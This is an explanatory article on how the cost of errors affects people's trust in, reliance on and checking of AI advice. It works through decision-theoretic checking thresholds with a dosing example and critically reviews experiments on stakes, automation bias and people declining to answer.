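# How the cost of an AI system's errors affects human trust in its advice, and what eye tracking shows about that trust

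## Trust, reliance and the cost of an error

People increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A program proposes a diagnosis, a loan decision or a route, and a person accepts the proposal, checks it or overrules it. Research on how people make that choice, usually called research on trust in automation, grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and industrial process control. One question in this field is whether people take into account how serious a mistake would be.

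In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor prescribes with the help of an AI system that reads the patient's record and proposes a dose. The system gets 2 doses in 100 wrong. A wrong dose would do almost nothing to a patient taking a vitamin supplement, but it could cause a fatal bleed in a patient taking a blood thinner. The system, the screen and the error rate are the same for both patients, so the cases differ only in how much harm an error could do.

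The stakes are the size of that harm, meaning the loss if the decision is wrong, however likely that is. Risk also takes the likelihood into account. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) quotes the definition of risk in ISO 12100, an international standard on the safety of machinery: the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose a wrong vitamin dose counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong dose of blood thinner as a loss of 1,000, and every wrong dose does its full harm. With an error rate of 2%, the expected loss from an unchecked prescription is 0.02 for the vitamin and 20 for the blood thinner. A pharmacist who catches half of the wrong doses halves both figures without changing the system's error rate, because risk depends on the probability of harm and a caught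 error does none.

Experiments don't always keep stakes and probability apart. Ebinger and her or his co-authors' own study is a case in point.

In a driving simulator, Ebinger and colleagues compared a calm drive with a "high-risk" one that combined heavy rain, small swerves towards the lane marking and a threat to half of the participants' pay. Drivers became warier in the high-risk drive, but the design cannot separate the effect of the threat to pay, which raised the cost of a failure, from the effect of the rain and swerves, which made a failure look more likely.

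### Trust, reliance and verification

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the older automation research, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Most later work uses this definition. The agent can be a person or a machine. The doctor is uncertain because she can't see which 2 doses in 100 are wrong, and she is vulnerable because the patient's health depends on the answer.

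Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that trust only becomes relevant when the person is unsure how the automation will perform and something is at risk if it performs badly. By that test, the vitamin prescription hardly calls for trust. An experiment in which nothing is at risk may therefore measure something other than trust, perhaps a general opinion of computers.

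Not all researchers define trust as an attitude. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See distinguish between beliefs about the system, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with each shaping the next. They separate them because a researcher who counts every accepted dose as trust cannot tell a doctor who accepts because the ward is full from one who accepts because she thinks the system is good.

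Reliance is behaviour, such as a doctor prescribing the dose that an AI system proposes. Verification is checking the advice against other evidence before acting on it. For example, the doctor might recalculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function, or ring the pharmacist. She can verify a dose and then rely on it.

Suppose she rates her trust in the system at 6 out of 7 for both patients. She accepts the vitamin dose at a glance but spends four minutes checking the blood thinner dose before accepting it. Her trust and final decision are the same in both cases, but her verification differs greatly. Reliance or verification that changes with the stakes is consequence-sensitive. In this example, neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of accepted doses would show that sensitivity.

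### How experience feeds back into trust

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. The system's early proposals match the doctor's own calculations, so she comes to believe it is competent, trusts it more and accepts more of its proposals. The results she then sees shape her next belief about its competence, and the loop repeats.

Trust and reliance can reinforce each other in either direction. A doctor who distrusts the system ignores it, so she learns little about how well it works and has no reason to trust it more. If she trusts it highly, she may check it less often, and her trust can keep growing even though the system occasionally fails. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in people's initial inclination to trust can therefore grow into a large one, with one person leaving everything to the automation and another doing everything by hand.

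They also describe how trust changes after a fault. A first-order differential equation, in which the effect of a single fault fades exponentially, fits the changes reasonably well. In the simplest version, if a fault initially lowers a person's trust by *D* points, trust is still *D*·e^(−*t*/*τ*) points below its earlier level after time *t*, where *τ* is a constant that sets the speed of recovery. With a drop of 20 points and a *τ* of five prescriptions, trust is still about 7 points below that level after five prescriptions and about 3 points below it after ten.

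All of this assumes that the person notices the fault, which is a big assumption when the fault is in advice. If the system recommends a wrong dose, the doctor won't find out unless she recalculates it or the patient is visibly harmed.

Trust and reliance can still differ. In Lee and See's model, trust is one of several things that shape a person's intention to rely on automation, along with workload, the effort of using the automation, perceived risk and the person's confidence in their own ability. A shortage of time can then stop the person from acting on that intention. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who may not trust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available. A customer may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

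In this model, the stakes can affect reliance in two ways. Perceived risk influences the intention to rely on the system separately from trust, so a doctor could become more careful with the blood thinner while trusting the system as much as before. But Lee and See also write that trust itself depends partly on the consequences of failures. Only experiments that record trust and behaviour separately can distinguish these two effects.

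*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance, which is roughly what one would expect if people who trust a system more check it less. Findings on drivers are less consistent. Ebinger and colleagues cite several studies in which trust correlated with how much drivers monitored the automation, and others in which it did not.

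### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Overtrust is more trust than the system's capabilities justify, and distrust is less. Trust can be about right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose the dosing system is wrong for 1 adult in 100 and for 1 child in 5. A doctor who trusts it equally for both may have about the right level of trust overall but trust it far too much for children. Such trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which means that trust is tied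 to particular functions of a system and to particular moments.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's performance, regardless of how serious an error would be. A doctor who knows that the system's error rate is exactly 2% has perfectly calibrated trust, but she still has to decide whether 2% is low enough to skip checking its advice on a blood thinner.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets out the common definition of appropriate reliance, which applies to individual decisions. A person relies appropriately by agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

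This standard is demanding because it judges each decision by how it turned out. Schemmer and colleagues note that some errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect. If all of a system's errors were like that and the system were more accurate than the person on average, the person would get the most answers right by always following it, but the definition would still count some of those decisions as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard, which is the best result anyone could reach by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation.

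### Answer, see the advice, answer again

A researcher who only sees the final decision can't tell reliance from coincidence. If the doctor and the system both favour the reduced dose, she may have followed it or she may have ignored it. The usual remedy comes from research on human advice, where the decision-maker is the "judge" and the source of advice is the "advisor". The judge-advisor procedure has three steps:

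1. The participant answers alone.
2. The participant sees the advice.
3. The participant answers again, and may keep or change the first answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure.

Say the doctor makes 100 decisions between a full and a reduced dose. These counts are invented:

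| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | Keeps the right answer in all 62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the wrong answer in all 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the right answer in 15, stays wrong in 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 4, switches to the wrong one in 6 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 70 cases in which the doctor's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell what the doctor relied on there. They compute two rates from the other 30.

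Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out wrong and receives right advice switches to it. The doctor was in this position 20 times and switched 15 times, so her rate is 15/20, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts out right and receives wrong advice keeps their own answer. The doctor was in this position 10 times and kept her answer 4 times, so her rate is 4/10, or 0.40.

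The two scores are more informative than the usual summary figures. The doctor's final answer agrees with the system in 91 of 100 cases, but this overstates her reliance on it, because in 70 of those cases they agreed from the start. She ends with 81 right answers, compared with 72 if she had worked alone and 82 if she had copied the system every time. Someone who always copies the system scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. If the doctor took the correct answer whenever either she or the system had it, she would score 1 on both and get 92 answers right.

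Both rates count a wrong vitamin dose the same as a wrong dose of blood thinner. To find out whether people respond to the stakes, a researcher has to compute the rates separately for minor and serious errors. Suppose the counts above are for vitamins, and with blood thinners the doctor refuses bad advice 7 times out of 10 instead of 4. If she still accepts good advice 15 times out of 20, she has become better at telling good advice from bad, and her total rises to 84. If she now accepts good advice only 9 times out of 20, she has just become harder to persuade, and her total falls to 78. Over-reliance drops by the same amount in both cases, so readers couldn't tell them apart from a report that gave only that drop.

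Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice makes them think about the case first, whereas a doctor on a ward may see the proposed dose before she has formed her own view. For that reason alone, people could well rely on the advice less in the laboratory than at work.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes justify.

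The resulting mistakes come in two forms. The doctor makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by prescribing an overdose that the system proposed even though the kidney results on the same screen indicate that the dose is too high. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system gave no warning, for example by missing a dangerous drug interaction. The judge-advisor procedure is suited to studying errors of commission because participants always receive advice. Studying errors of omission requires a different set-up, in which participants monitor a system that sometimes fails to raise an alarm.

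It is still unclear whether people trust AI advice less, check it more or reject it more often when an error would have worse consequences but is no more likely. Much checking consists of looking, so eye tracking might show such a change, but this is also an open question. In one attempt to infer trust from gaze, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, trained a model to recognise overtrust and undertrust from eye movements, though with data from only ten people.

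## How much checking a given error cost justifies

The doctor can decide when to check the dosing system by picking the option with the smallest expected loss, which is the usual rule in decision theory. The figures below are invented, but the method works for any figures. It also implies that the stakes should make no difference in a common kind of experiment.

### When the stakes cancel

Suppose the doctor has to choose between a full and a reduced dose by following either the system's answer or her own. The system is right 90% of the time and she is right 80%. A wrong answer costs *C*, whether the dose is too high or too low.

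Following the system loses 0.10*C* on average and following her own judgement loses 0.20*C*, so the system's answer is better at every value of *C*. With a *C* of 1,000, for example, the losses are 100 and 200. A doctor who goes with her own answer because she feels that a blood thinner is too dangerous to leave to a machine doubles her patient's expected loss.

She might object that only the disagreements matter. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, then in 100 cases the system alone is right in 18 and she alone is right in 8, so the system is right in 69% of the 26 disagreements. To justify overruling it, she needs evidence about the particular patient that makes her answer more probable than the system's, such as a kidney result the system never received. *C* doesn't affect that comparison either.

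If participants in an experiment can only accept or reject the advice, and both kinds of error cost the same, they have no reason to accept it less often when *C* goes up. An unchanged acceptance rate might therefore mean that they ignored the stakes or that they responded to them correctly.

However, the doctor's 80% isn't fixed. She could think for longer and perhaps get to 85%. The extra thinking takes time, as a check would, so the stakes do matter in deciding whether to do it.

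### What a check is worth

Let the system be wrong 10% of the time, as before, and let a check cost 1 unit of time and effort. The check catches 80% of the system's errors, and the doctor then prescribes the right dose. It also leads her to overturn 5% of the system's correct doses by mistake. Over 100 prescriptions, the expected results are:

| | No checking | Checking every dose |
|---|---|---|
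| Errors when the system is wrong (10 cases) | 10 | 2 |
| Errors when the system is right (90 cases) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Total errors | 10 | 6.5 |
| Cost of the checks | 0 | 100 |

Per prescription, the check removes 0.08 errors and adds 0.045. Her net gain is (0.08 − 0.045)*C* minus the 1 unit that the check costs, or 0.035*C* − 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when *C* is greater than 1/0.035, or about 28.6.

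A doctor who forgets to count the correct doses she overturns will estimate the gain from each check as 0.08*C* and start checking when *C* passes 12.5. At a *C* of 20, she thinks each check gains her 0.6 units, but it loses her 0.3.

In general, let *p* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *d* the share of wrong advice that a check catches, *f* the share of right advice that it wrongly overturns, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

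*C* > *k* / (*p*·*d* − (1 − *p*)·*f*)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is zero or negative, the check adds at least as many errors as it removes, and no stakes are high enough to justify it. With the *d* and *f* used here, that happens whenever the system is wrong less than about 5.9% of the time.

The dosing system with the 2% error rate is below that line. In 100 prescriptions, this check would remove 1.6 errors and add 4.9. For the blood thinner, where a wrong dose counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 53. So "check more when more is at stake" is bad advice for someone who checks a good system poorly. She needs a better check. If careful recalculation overturned only 1 correct dose in 200 and still caught 80% of the errors, it would be worthwhile when *C* is above about 90. She should then check the blood thinner but not the vitamin.

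Higher stakes can also justify a different kind of check. Suppose the system is wrong 10% of the time, as before, and that ringing the pharmacist costs 10 units, catches 95% of errors and overturns 1% of correct doses. The net gain from the call is 0.086*C* − 10, compared with 0.035*C* − 1 for the quick check. The doctor should do neither when *C* is below 28.6, use the quick check when it is between 28.6 and about 176, and make the call when it is higher. An experimenter who recorded only whether she checked would miss the switch from the quick check to the call.

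So far every piece of advice has had the same chance of being wrong, which makes the answer all or nothing: check every dose or none. Real cases differ. The doctor may know that the system struggles with children, or the screen may show how confident the system is in each dose. She should then check the cases in which an error is likely enough, and the line falls as the stakes rise. For the quick check it falls like this:

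| Loss from an error (*C*) | Check when the probability of an error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17.6% |
| 30 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.0% |

The optimal checking rate is the share of cases above the line. Raising the loss from 10 to 100 moves the line by more than ten percentage points, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 moves it by only about one. So an experiment comparing "serious" with "catastrophic" errors might find hardly any difference in how often people check, even if everyone checked at the optimal rate.

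The doctor may also be able to refer the case to a specialist. Suppose the specialist is always right and a referral has a fixed cost of 3. Accepting the system's dose without a check loses 0.10*C* on average, so between these two options she should refer the patient when *C* exceeds 30. The confidence she needs to accept the dose rather than refer the patient is 1 − 3/*C*, which is 70% when an error costs 10 and 99% when it costs 300.

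### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Stakes can also matter in a forced choice if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose the system screens prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions and finds none for a patient, but the doctor knows that 15 in 100 of the patients it clears have one anyway. She can still switch to another drug.

If she switches needlessly, the patient bears the cost of a false alarm, *C*_FA, perhaps a slightly less effective drug. If she ignores a real interaction, the cost is that of a miss, *C*_M. With *P* as the probability of an interaction, switching loses (1 − *P*)·*C*_FA on average and ignoring loses *P*·*C*_M. Switching is better when

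*P* > *C*_FA / (*C*_FA + *C*_M)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, a person should act only when the probability of a problem is above 50%, so they should ignore a 15% probability. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10% and they should act on the same 15%. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 9, the expected cost is 0.85 for acting (0.85 × 1) and 1.35 for ignoring the risk (0.15 × 9).

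The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it. An experimenter who raises "the stakes" therefore has to say which error became more costly.

The change also applies only to all-clears. As misses become more costly, the doctor should be less willing to accept an all-clear, but she has no reason to ignore warnings. If 60% of the system's warnings are correct, she should act on a warning at either cost ratio. Her overall rate of agreement with the system combines both kinds of advice, so it may barely change if the system rarely gives an all-clear in doubtful cases.

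The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a person or a machine should do a job. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value criterion for tasks that require detecting a failure. It combines the probabilities of misses and false alarms for the human and for the automation with the probability that a failure occurs, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones.

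In a simple example that counts only the costs, a nurse misses 20% of equipment failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. An automatic alarm misses only 5% of failures but goes off falsely in 10% of normal cases. If 1 case in 100 is a failure, the automatic alarm has the lower expected loss only when a miss costs more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm. If 1 case in 10 is a failure, a ratio of 4.8 is enough. Neither is more accurate on both kinds of error, so the better choice depends on what the errors cost and how common failures are. It would be sensible to rely more on the automatic alarm as misses became more serious, so higher stakes don't always call for less reliance on automation.

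### Complacency needs a benchmark

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how operators supervise automated systems, argued in 2000 that nobody can diagnose complacency without first working out how much checking the error rate and the stakes justify. A missed fault is poor evidence of complacency, because a person who checks at the optimal rate will miss faults too.

The figures above support them. At a *C* of 20, the best policy is to skip the quick check, and 10 wrong doses in 100 get through. At a *C* of 100, a doctor whose only option is the quick check should check everything, and 2 of the system's errors still get through. An investigator who saw only those errors might call the doctor complacent in both cases. Moray and Inagaki objected to the blame that word carries, writing that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an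 article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

Competing work makes complacency harder to identify. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The cost of a check is also highest then, because it includes whatever the person could have done instead. If a busy ward raises the cost of the quick check from 1 to 4, the error cost *C* at which the check is justified rises from 28.6 to about 114. A doctor who stops checking at a *C* of 50 because the ward has filled up is therefore right to do so, but she should still check at a *C* of 500.

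*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a benchmark model to data from an earlier experiment. The model assigns a cost to how participants divided their attention in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way than they needed to, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this doesn't fit the explanation that they monitored badly because they were complacent.

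In this model, the optimal way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. That result holds for this simulation and its cost function, but not in general. In the dosing example, the error rate can determine whether a check is worth making at all. A researcher who used the benchmark for a different task could easily get the wrong answer.

Someone who checks too little may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and accepted it. For this reason, Gemma Innes-Jones recommends talking about the perception and tolerance of risk instead of complacency. An Aerossurance article that discusses her 2012 conference paper also describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. The track workers had already walked back from their work site once with trains running, and because nothing had happened, they assumed they could do the same after lunch. One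 safe walk is very weak evidence about a rare danger, so this looks more like a mistake about probability than indifference to the risk. Better information might correct such a mistake, but it would do less for someone who knew the risk and took it anyway.

To apply the benchmark in a study of AI advice, a researcher needs all the quantities in the checking formula and a count of the checks people actually make. Eye tracking can help count these checks.

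### The price of effort

The cost of a check has so far been a made-up number. That cost is central to how Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain over-reliance in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Other researchers had attributed over-reliance to cognitive biases or badly calibrated trust. Vasconcelos and her co-authors argue that people choose strategically, though perhaps not consciously, whether to rely on the AI, do the task alone, or verify the AI's answer. People weigh the effort and time each option takes against what they stand to gain from a right answer, and choose the one that seems most worthwhile. For example, they rarely accept a suggested automatic reply to an important email to their boss.

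This account could explain why, in most experiments, people's over-reliance on an AI system did not fall when it explained its answers. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people spot its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations often took about as much effort to check as doing the task. Such an explanation does not change *k*, so there is no reason to expect people to check more.

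The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could check the answer by following the route.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance (how often people accepted wrong suggestions) in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are very tedious to solve by eye. People over-relied more when the route was written out in words ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow than the highlighted line. In one version, seen by only 15 people, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. A larger bonus for each correct maze also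 reduced over-reliance, as the account predicts.

The last of the five studies suggests that people will give up money to make checking easier. Participants chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a lower payment, at first 50 credits, for doing one with an explanation as well. After each choice, the program adjusted the lower payment to make the two options more evenly matched. After five choices, the gap between the payments gave an estimate of what the explanation was worth to that person. A highlighted route was worth about 17 credits more in a medium maze than in an easy one. In medium mazes, it was worth about 19 credits more than a written route.

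These results show that people respond to the cost of checking in the direction the formula predicts, but not that they check the right amount, since nobody compared the participants with an optimum. The main outcome, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, also leaves out the right suggestions they rejected. In an exploratory analysis, however, highlighted routes made people more accurate in the hardest mazes, so the extra checking there was probably worthwhile.

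The account is about reliance more than trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to exclude trust from the experiments through measures such as not telling participants how accurate the AI was. They also say that a maze is a low-stakes task and that their findings may not apply to decisions with much worse consequences.

### What the models leave out

The calculations assume that the doctor cares only about the patient's loss and her own effort, but she may also care about who gets the blame. In the earlier forced choice, the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and *C* is 100. Following the system loses 10 on average, and following her own judgement loses 20. If the hospital treats an error as far worse when the doctor "just did what the computer said", and this adds 150 to her personal loss, her average loss from following the system rises to 25. She then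 does better for herself by following her own judgement, but her patients do worse. A hospital that punished doctors for overruling the system would instead push them towards following it. In either case, her behaviour could change with the stakes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

Expected loss also treats one loss of 1,000 as equal to a thousand losses of 1, but a risk-averse person will give up more than the expected saving to make a large loss less likely. At a *C* of 25, the quick check saves 0.875 on average and costs 1, so by the formula it isn't worth making. Someone to whom a loss of 25 feels like a loss of 40 would make it, and it's hard to call that a mistake. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for choosing between a human and automation. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than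 gains of the same size, as a reason why high-stakes decisions may not follow the pattern seen in their maze tasks. If people in an experiment check "too much" when errors are serious, they may just be risk-averse.

But the doctor rarely knows *p*. Even a system with a 14% error rate would get 20 doses in a row right about 1 time in 20, so if she has seen 20 correct doses and no errors, she still can't rule out a rate that high. This uncertainty doesn't change the calculation for a single prescription, because only her average estimate of *p* matters there. The uncertainty matters a great deal if she will use the system for years.

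Suppose the system is equally likely to be a good one that is wrong 1% of the time or a bad one that is wrong 19% of the time. Her average estimate of the error rate is 10%, so at a *C* of 25 the quick check is again not worth doing under the formula. But if the system is the bad one, each check gains her about 1.8 units, or almost 1,800 over the next thousand prescriptions. If it is the good one, each check loses her about 2. A few dozen early checks would lose her well under 100 units and give her a fair idea of which system she has. The best plan is to check more than the formula justifies when the system is new, and then continue or stop depending on the results.

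## Experiments in which errors cost the participant something

To test whether people check more carefully when more is at stake, experimenters take money from participants who make errors, because no ethics committee would let them endanger patients. The loss is small, but the experimenters know its size, so they can compare participants' behaviour with the calculations for the doctor. According to those calculations, a larger loss can give people a reason to check more, or to decline to answer if the rules allow it, but it doesn't always give them a reason to accept advice less often.

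Earlier experiments on the cost of errors had mixed results. Ebinger and colleagues cite a general decision-making task in which people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions cost more, and a study of navigation suggestions in which people relied on them just as much in riskier situations. They also cite a study of decision assistance under risk in which people's trust did not match how much they verified. Newer experiments with AI advice help explain why such results can differ.

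### Hotel reviews and a shrinking bonus

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Each participant judged 16 reviews using the judge-advisor procedure and never learned whether an answer was right.

Forty participants expected a fixed payment. Another 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for every wrong answer. In the high-stakes half of their reviews, each error would take $0.80 off a possible $2, and in the low-stakes half, each would take $0.10 off a possible $1. Three errors would use up the high-stakes bonus, but someone who got all eight low-stakes reviews wrong would still keep $0.20. The researchers eventually paid everyone the same bonus, so no one actually lost money for their errors.

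Accuracy did not improve under pressure, despite the paper's subtitle, *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Participants on fixed pay got 48% right, and those under pressure got 49% right overall, with 48% in the high-stakes half and 49% in the low-stakes half.

Haduong and Smith rest their claim on relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) and relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice). They also ran a second experiment, with 76 other workers, in which the AI explained its verdict by highlighting the words that had pushed it towards "genuine" or "fake". The comparisons with fixed pay came out like this:

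| Loss per error | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | More often (*p* = 0.008) | No difference (*p* = 0.995) |
| $0.10 | No clear difference (*p* = 0.530) | Less often (*p* = 0.013) |
| $0.80, with explanations | No clear difference (*p* = 0.553) | Less often, but not clearly |
| $0.10, with explanations | No clear difference (*p* = 0.261) | Less often (*p* = 0.009) |

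Only the top left cell of the table supports the claim that pressure improves reliance. Haduong and Smith write in their abstract that people use advice more appropriately at high stakes whether or not the AI explains itself. With explanations, however, neither rate was clearly better than under fixed pay. They suspect that the explanations were too persuasive, although some of the highlighting made little sense, such as treating the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review.

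Even the one favourable result has a tiny effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.023. This measure compares every score in one group with every score in the other. If that figure is right, the share of pairs in which the participant under pressure scored higher was only 2.3 percentage points larger than the share in which the participant on fixed pay did.

The effect size also seems inconsistent with the *p*-value. With one score per person in groups of 40 and 45, a correlation of 0.023 should give a *p*-value of about 0.86, and ties between scores wouldn't bring it anywhere near the reported 0.008. One of the figures may be wrong, or the analysis may have counted individual decisions instead of people. That would treat eight answers from one person as answers from eight people, which can make chance differences look significant.

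The fixed-pay group lost nothing for mistakes, yet it resisted wrong advice better than people did in the low-stakes reviews. That is hard to reconcile with Haduong and Smith's suggestion that people were careless with these reviews because mistakes cost so little. A contrast effect might explain the result, since everyone under pressure saw both low-stakes and high-stakes reviews, and ten cents looks trivial next to eighty. If so, the low-stakes reviews show how people act when they are saving their effort for something more important, not how they respond to a small loss on its own.

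A simpler reading of the first experiment is that pressure made people change their answers more often, but not more accurately. Participants under pressure changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% on fixed pay. These changes were unlikely to help much, because neither the advice nor the participants did better than chance. The classifier was 86% accurate on its usual test set, but the researchers picked 18 reviews, including two for practice, so that it got half of them wrong. When people who can't tell fake reviews from real ones check an answer, they add about as many errors as they catch, so under the checking formula no loss is large enough to justify the check.

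The closest measure of how much people checked the advice is the time they spent on it. They spent an average of 69.2 seconds in the high-stakes half and 62.6 seconds in the low-stakes half. The gap was wider when the advice was wrong, at 66.5 against 56.0 seconds. Times varied so much between cases that neither difference was significant, and a slow response might mean that someone reread the advice carefully or that they stepped away from the task.

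Haduong and Smith rejected about 75% of submissions because workers failed attention checks, were distracted or used AI to write their answers. This was sensible quality control, but it means the results come only from workers who were already paying attention. Pressure may have a larger or smaller effect on others.

### When people can decline to answer

The hotel participants had to choose "genuine" or "fake" even when they had no idea. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people leave a question unanswered. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI advice came from the language model Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost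 every time.

In two of the experiments, participants could not win or lose money on their answers. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

The remaining three experiments crossed access to AI advice with a payment rule. Under that rule, a right answer earned $0.10, a wrong answer lost $0.10 and no answer earned nothing. In one experiment, participants read the rule once at the start and rated their confidence after each question. In the next, a reminder of the rule appeared with every question and there were no confidence ratings. The last was the same, except that the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. Each cell below gives the figure without money at stake and then with it:

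| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule stated once** | | |
| No AI | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| AI on request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| **Rule repeated** | | |
| No AI | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| AI on request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| **Rule repeated, advice automatic** | | |
| No AI | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| AI shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Participants who could choose whether to ask the AI for advice asked less often when errors cost them money. Those who read the rule once asked 4.93 times out of six on average, compared with 5.44 when errors cost nothing. With reminders, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three experiments, participants also got more answers right when errors cost them money. Where the advice appeared automatically, they couldn't have improved by not asking, so more of them must have seen the wrong answer and rejected it.

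But most of the damage remained even with reminders and money at stake. People with access to AI declined only 8% of the questions, against 41% for people without it, and got 16% right, against 27%. At those rates, the payment rule costs the average person with AI access about 36 cents over six questions and the average person without it about 3 cents, while someone who declines every question loses nothing. For comparison, the basic fee for taking part was £0.30.

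Marcoccia and her co-authors predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but it didn't. With reminders, stakes raised the rate of declining by about 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it, and the two increases weren't statistically distinguishable. In relative terms, the rate rose by about a quarter without AI and roughly quadrupled with it. AI access therefore left people equally sensitive to stakes when the effect is measured in percentage points, and more sensitive when it is measured in relative terms.

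Participants may have weighed the possible loss correctly but kept answering because they badly underestimated how likely it was. Under the payment rule, answering makes money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and this would still be true if the amounts were $1,000. In the experiment with confidence ratings, participants with AI access and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If that is roughly the probability they had in mind, they would have expected to gain an average of 4.7 cents per question by answering.

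The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people ignore the stakes, reminding them or raising the penalty might help. If they think they are probably right, raising the penalty and the reward equally gives them no reason to decline, though it might give them a reason to look for more evidence. A confidence rating isn't a probability, and confidence in one's own answer isn't the same as trust in the AI that supplied it. Still, the ratings are more consistent with people misjudging the odds than with people ignoring the penalty.

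Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That would follow if participants had known how bad the tool was. The researchers also put the questions to better-known systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were often right on all but the hardest question. A participant used to such systems had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments do establish that people with AI access didn't discover from the answers themselves that this AI was guessing.

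People without AI should also have declined more questions. With reminders and money at stake, they answered 59% of the questions and got 27% of all the questions right, so fewer than half of their answers were correct.

Almost all of the advice in the film experiments was wrong, so rejecting it was almost always right. The results therefore can't distinguish participants who learned to spot bad answers from those who became suspicious of everything. Ignoring the advice when the stakes rose would work very well in these experiments, but a doctor who treated her dosing system that way might harm her patients. The hotel study, by contrast, included some advice worth taking.

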